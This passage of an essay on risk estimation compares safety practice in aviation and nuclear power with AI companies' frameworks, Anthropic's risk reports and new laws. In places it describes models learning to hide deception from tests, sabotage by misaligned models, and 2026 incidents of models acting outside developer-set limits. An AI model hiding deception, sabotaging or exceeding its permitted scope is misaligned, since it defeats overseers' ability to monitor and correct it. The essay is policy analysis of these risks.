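Airliners have to meet the much stricter limit mentioned earlier, of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Regulators began with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to faults in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them:

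1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Engineers can show that some hardware meets this limit without testing it for a billion hours. If each of two independent parts has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. This calculation doesn't work for two computers running the same program, because a bug can make both fail at once. Programs written by separate teams aren't fully independent either, since programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

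The alternative is to test the software as a whole. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, explained why this can't work for such a strict limit. By the 3/n rule, a test would have to run without a failure for

3 × 1,000,000,000 hours ≈ 340,000 years

Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years, and the test would have to reproduce the conditions of real flights. If the programmers changed the software, they could no longer rely on the earlier test hours. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a good record proves little without other evidence. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees the software run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect only a 50% chance that it gets through the next 1,000.

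Aviation regulators therefore ask software developers to follow a strict process of reviews and tests rather than to provide a measured failure rate. The process becomes more demanding as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. It has a good record, but it doesn't prove that the software meets the one-in-a-billion limit.

### What carries over to AI

Numerical risk estimates were most useful in these industries when engineers understood the parts, kept designs stable for years and could learn from many small failures. AI developers have no equivalent of a pump whose failure rate they can look up. An AI model is also more like aircraft software than aircraft hardware, because every copy has the same flaws.

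One apparent advantage of AI is that a company can run a huge number of copies. A million copies would accumulate three billion hours of use in about four months. But those hours would be good evidence only about ordinary use, not about a rare situation in which the model could cause a catastrophe. They also wouldn't be independent, because a single trigger, such as a new trick for bypassing safeguards, could affect a million copies on the same day. And if the company replaced the model after six months, it would have to start collecting evidence again.

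AI models fail often, which should help developers learn, as near misses did in aviation. The engineer writing for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. Tests that tempt a model to deceive its developers can make a hidden failure evident. But if developers train the model to pass those tests, they may teach it to hide the deception better. The measured failure rate would then fall, which would look like progress, while the danger grew. Reactor analysts never had to allow for this, because parts such as pumps can't learn to hide their failures.

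AI oversight is also less developed. Because the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its safety work to the NRC. According to Touzet and colleagues, governments still have to decide who should model AI risks, who should audit the risk models and whether an international body should set the standards.

In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues at SaferAI reviewed five industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines), all of which combine probabilities with fixed requirements. Banks, for example, calculate a loss that they should exceed on only 5% of days. That figure doesn't measure how large the losses on those days could be, so regulators also make banks show that they could survive a specified recession.

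The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight relies least on probabilities. To certify a submarine, it requires measurements or test results and doesn't accept probabilities as evidence, because nobody can verify them. Engineers do use probabilities to help improve the design when they deal with new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries. An AI company that followed the same practice would use risk estimates to find weaknesses in its safeguards but not to prove that a model is safe to release.

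Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs firm guarantees as well as estimates, and that the probability of the worst harms must be zero. The industries they reviewed don't support the second claim. For example, an airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. That rule guarantees that the aircraft can survive one specified failure, but the aircraft can still crash if both engines fail.

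AI companies could adopt similar rules, such as having to show that they can shut down every copy of a model they run even if their monitoring system fails. Touzet and colleagues warn that nobody can list all the accidents a general-purpose AI might cause, and that a model might find ways around a rule. These are good reasons not to treat such rules as complete, but reactor designers' lists of possible accidents were also incomplete.

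The MIRI essay compares AI with American refineries, where the largest single risk that well-run companies routinely accept is very roughly a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of one death. For AI, the essay uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of experts, a 5% to 10% chance of human extinction. The engineer expects that a mature industry facing such a risk would stop work immediately.

A refinery wouldn't accept a survey as a risk assessment, and the engineer acknowledges that 5% is the total for a whole field, not a yearly figure for one project. But the comparison doesn't depend on a precise number. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would quit the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is more than a thousand times higher than that. However, Compton's colleagues could use known physics to calculate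 whether the atmosphere would ignite, while AI researchers have no comparable theory.

The engineer also says that mature industries only begin operations whose safety they can guarantee to the required level of confidence. That may be true of refineries now, but it wasn't true of nuclear power when it was as new as advanced AI is today. The Hanford reactors broke the safety committee's distance rule and nobody could estimate their risk, but the government kept them running because it wanted the plutonium.

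## Whether estimates improve the decisions of AI companies and regulators

AI companies also go ahead without a reliable estimate of the danger. Most leading companies publish a safety framework, a policy that explains which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds but no numerical risk threshold, such as a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe that the company would refuse to exceed.

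### How the companies decide

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels", but it gave no figure for "acceptable". In February 2026 it stopped promising to follow this rule even if other companies didn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on several developers, so if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that, on balance, a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow.

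Anthropic now recommends that any developer whose models reach certain abilities make "a strong argument" that the models won't cause particular harms. Some of these capability thresholds contain numbers, but the numbers describe what AI can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. For example, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic explains that if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

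Every three to six months, Anthropic produces a Risk Report in which its staff assess the residual risk from each threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

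OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework puts a number on the severity of harm but not on the likelihood of harm the company will accept. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model is rated "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new routes. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal group advises whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leaders decide.

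The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in much the same way. It lists abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company added no safeguards. When a model has one of these abilities, staff write a safety case, and the company then releases the model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, which is a risk threshold that a company chooses for itself. The companies often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching any condition, numerical or not, that an outsider could check.

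The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score 54% overall. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas people are still working out how to analyse AI risk.

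Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which built the cyberattack models, and their criteria come from an earlier proposal for managing AI risk that favours explicit risk tolerances. Someone who thinks AI risk can't be estimated wouldn't mark a company down for failing to give a number. The researchers also scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. But their main reason for wanting a stated tolerance is a good one. A company without one still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't see that level or notice if it rises.

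Stelling and colleagues also worry that several companies measure their risk against their competitors'. Suppose five companies each create a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. Together they create a risk of about 1%, but each can truthfully say that most of it comes from the others. Anthropic's rule on board approval partly guards against this, and the company has also promised to acknowledge when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms.

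### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring a numerical estimate. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must model how each risk could lead to harm and estimate its probability and severity. They may give the estimate as a probability distribution, but also as a score, a grid or a description in words.

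Signatories to the Code must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They may not go ahead if it is unacceptable. The Code therefore requires an estimate but lets each company choose the form of the estimate and how much risk to accept. The European Commission, which enforces the rules through its AI Office, gained the power in August 2026 to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There is little experience yet of how the AI Office will treat a company that gives its estimate as a single word, such as "low".

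California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promised to stay below a 1-in-10,000 risk could be fined if its own staff calculated 1 in 1,000, but a failure to keep risk "acceptable" would be hard to prove. GovAI notes that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also builds on the companies' frameworks.

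The law and the companies also define "catastrophic" differently. Under California law, an incident can qualify if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic uses the word for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with the legal definition in separate documents. A company could truthfully rate the risk of these global harms very low while the risk of an incident that met California's definition was substantial, and a reader who saw only the rating couldn't tell which risk it referred to.

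### Setting thresholds with estimates

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, so that the estimates could influence a model's release without deciding it. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people a year would try to start a pandemic with a particular model, and a government accepts at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that any of them succeeds. To help set the threshold, experts would estimate how likely each attempt is to succeed at different model scores on a biology test.

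| Test score | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Yearly chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 70% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The company would then require stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 70%, or 50% if it wants to allow for the experts being ten times too optimistic. When a model is ready for release, staff only have to compare its score with the threshold. They can argue about the estimate months earlier, when no launch depends on it. But people may forget where the threshold came from. If the number of people trying rose to 10,000, the 70% threshold would be too lenient, and staff couldn't tell this from the model's test score.

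Experts who met at Oxford in June 2025 gave compatible advice, recommending numbers where people can model the risk and scenarios where the error bars would be too wide. Under this rule, a company might estimate yearly losses from ransomware but plan for loss of control by working through scenarios. As in break-even analysis, the error bars are too wide for a release decision if the company's limit falls inside them.

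### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning about risk than most companies, so its reports are a good test of how useful verbal ratings are. Anthropic described Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk" when it introduced them in February 2026, but the first one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), gives its overall ratings in words. It rates the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three threats as very low, sometimes adding "but not negligible". One of the three is sabotage, in which a model misuses its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

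In the report, Anthropic illustrates how serious sabotage could be with the example of an AI that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. This is a relative increase, so its absolute size depends on the original likelihood, which the example leaves out. If the original likelihood is 0.1%, a 50% increase adds 0.05 percentage points, but if it is 10%, the same increase adds 5 percentage points. Readers can't calculate the absolute risk from the 50% figure and the words "very low".

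Anthropic nevertheless concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Readers can't check this conclusion, though it may be true. A disaster that kills 5 billion people has an expected death toll of 5,000 if "very low" means 1 in a million, and 5 million if it means 1 in 1,000. The benefits of Anthropic's work include safety research and informing the public about AI, which are hard to weigh against either figure.

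The rating for harm caused by misaligned models (those that act on aims their developers didn't intend) changed. Anthropic also changed its definition of the threat slightly over the year.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and others | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
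| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Models including the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The April rating shows one weakness of using words. Anthropic believed the risk had gone up, but not enough to move it out of "very low", so it had to add a phrase to express the increase. In June, the summary of its report on Mythos 5 mistakenly gave the risk as "low", while a later section gave "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. Two months later it changed the wording from "very low" to "low" on purpose, and most news coverage led with the change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

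Anthropic attributes the August change in the rating to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. During these tests in 2026, models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, acted outside the limits their developers had set.

Anthropic's August report also came close to a numerical model. As the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes it, the company divided the risk from misaligned models into several parts and wrote each main part as a product:

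risk = chance that the problem occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

It then argued that enough of these factors were small, using terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". As with the cyberattack models, a critic can dispute one factor at a time. But these terms can't be multiplied to give a definite answer, so two people who agree on every term can disagree about the result.

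Verbal risk ratings are also hard to combine reliably. Anthropic said it rated the overall risk "low" because of its uncertainty, and thezvi reports that the main arguments alone would have supported "very low". He points out that Anthropic had separately rated one part of that risk, that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk had to be at least "low" even without the extra uncertainty. Numerical ratings would have made this obvious.

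### Whether a number would have been easier to check

A forecast of a very rare event is almost as hard to check as the words "very low". Suppose Anthropic had written in February that the chance of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe within six months was 1 in 10,000. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they wouldn't have proved the estimate wrong, but they wouldn't have proved it right either.

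But a numerical estimate would have made Anthropic show how much the incidents changed its mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it started out 90% sure that its monitoring was good. If the monitoring is good, there is a 5% chance that staff miss a serious incident for weeks, and if it is poor, the chance is 50%. After such an incident, the probability that the monitoring is poor is

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

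If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 with good monitoring and 1 in 1,000 with poor monitoring, a higher chance of poor monitoring can raise the overall estimate from about 1 in 9,200 to about 1 in 1,900, nearly a fivefold increase. Someone who reads only that the risk went from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether Anthropic thinks it doubled or grew a hundredfold.

Missed incidents matter because much of Anthropic's argument depends on noticing bad behaviour. thezvi objects that the company discovered its own incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through old tests. He says the review covered 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended internet access, and found three serious incidents. That is a measured failure rate of about 1 in 47,000, but it applies only to those cybersecurity tests and may be quite different for ordinary work. Still, a company could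 forecast a rate like this, and outsiders could later compare the forecast with the result.

For example, a company could publish its estimate of the chance that, within six months, one of its models will act outside its permitted scope and staff will take more than a week to notice. If it said 2% and this happened twice in a year, people would have good reason to distrust its other estimates. This seems more useful than estimating the probability of catastrophe, because people could see that the company was wrong while the harm was still small.

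Safeguards are another place where numbers would help. In February, Anthropic counted filters that block requests for help with biological weapons among its reasons for a "very low" rating. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters weren't running on contractors' conversations, of which there were 133 million. The discovery led Anthropic to take a less favourable view of its February verdict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, but 5% of requests never pass through them. The share that gets through is

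(0.95 × 0.01) + 0.05 ≈ 6%

instead of the 1% that the company expected. If the February report had stated what share of conversations the filters covered, Anthropic could have calculated the effect of the gap as soon as it found it. Somebody might also have found the gap sooner, because to write down "100%" an employee would have had to check.

Outsiders can still hold a company to account when it describes risk in words. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of the February report about automated research, where Anthropic had rated the risk "very low". METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support the rating, and criticised the argument's rigour and Anthropic's interpretation of its results. It could do this because Anthropic had written out its reasons and shared some unpublished material. The reviewers would have had much less to examine if Anthropic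 had given only a figure, such as 0.01%.

Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at other times, but thezvi notes that it hadn't done so for the August report.

### The case that numbers do harm

Some critics think numerical risk assessment would make decisions worse. The law professor Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that regulators who manage risk tend to neglect harms that are hard to quantify. For example, a regulator can count the hours a company saves by using AI to screen job applicants, but can't count the indignity of being rejected by a machine that can't explain its decision. Kaminski also argues that risk regulation makes policy choices look technical. An engineer may be able to calculate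 that a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, but whether to impose that risk on people, or build the system at all, is a political question.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced the established methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones of their own. They believe this lets the military adopt AI systems that wouldn't meet the standards for other dangerous equipment, and that fears of an arms race or human extinction help justify the lower standards. They want the public to decide democratically how much risk is acceptable.

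Kaminski's worries apply to AI safety priorities. The cyberattack models measure damage in dollars, but a loss of political freedom has no obvious unit. A foundation that funded only what it could measure would spend too much on ransomware and too little on the concentration of power. A foundation should therefore treat a missing estimate as a gap in its knowledge and not assume that the risk is zero.

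But people who avoid numbers make the same choices less visibly. thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the main threats in its August report. The company decided which harms were catastrophic enough to include, rather than deriving the list from a calculation, and Kaminski wants people to debate this sort of policy choice. Calling a risk "low" also involves a judgement about how much danger is tolerable, but "low" is harder to dispute than "1 in 10,000" because it doesn't specify an amount.

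Khlaaf and West's argument supports strict limits that companies can't choose for themselves. Older industries often express such limits as numbers, like the one-in-a-billion rule for airliners. If a regulator relaxed that rule to one in a million, everyone could see that it was a thousand times weaker. A change in wording is harder to judge. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". thezvi thinks the new wording is reasonable for the main danger but worries that it covers only the route in which AI replaces scarce human experts. Both judgments may be right, but the published text doesn't show how many dangerous models the old wording would have caught and the new one would miss.

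Stating a limit as a number doesn't stop a company from moving it. thezvi expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. A company with a numerical limit could instead keep the limit and adjust its estimate. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the first calculation gives 1 in 8,000, staff who want to release the model will look only for mistakes that made the risk seem too high, as NASA's managers did with the Shuttle. To prevent this, someone with no stake in the release has to check the estimate, and a verbal rating needs the same check.

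### Whether an estimate has changed a decision

No AI company or regulator appears to have publicly documented changing a decision because a numerical estimate of catastrophic risk was too high. The closest cases involve capability thresholds and verbal ratings. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automated research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case about misalignment. But Anthropic said that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Because of this uncertainty, it had already promised to write a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

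The higher rating in August is weaker evidence that assessments affect decisions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly. The company did decide not to release Model 2, but nothing public shows that the new rating was the cause, and thezvi suggests several possible reasons, including that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work.

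AI companies have hardly tried quantitative risk estimates, so it is too early to conclude that the estimates are useless to them. In nuclear power, Rasmussen's calculations identified a neglected type of accident before one happened. An AI company that estimated each step of a sabotage scenario might also discover that it had put too much effort into one safeguard and too little into another.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before they start a large training run. Deciding earlier makes sense if a model can do harm during training and testing, but the decision would depend more on forecasts, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic has already had trouble with a rule of this kind. Its first policy included a safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before a model trained with six times as much effective computing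 power became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it couldn't use its methods to predict the buffer with confidence and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.
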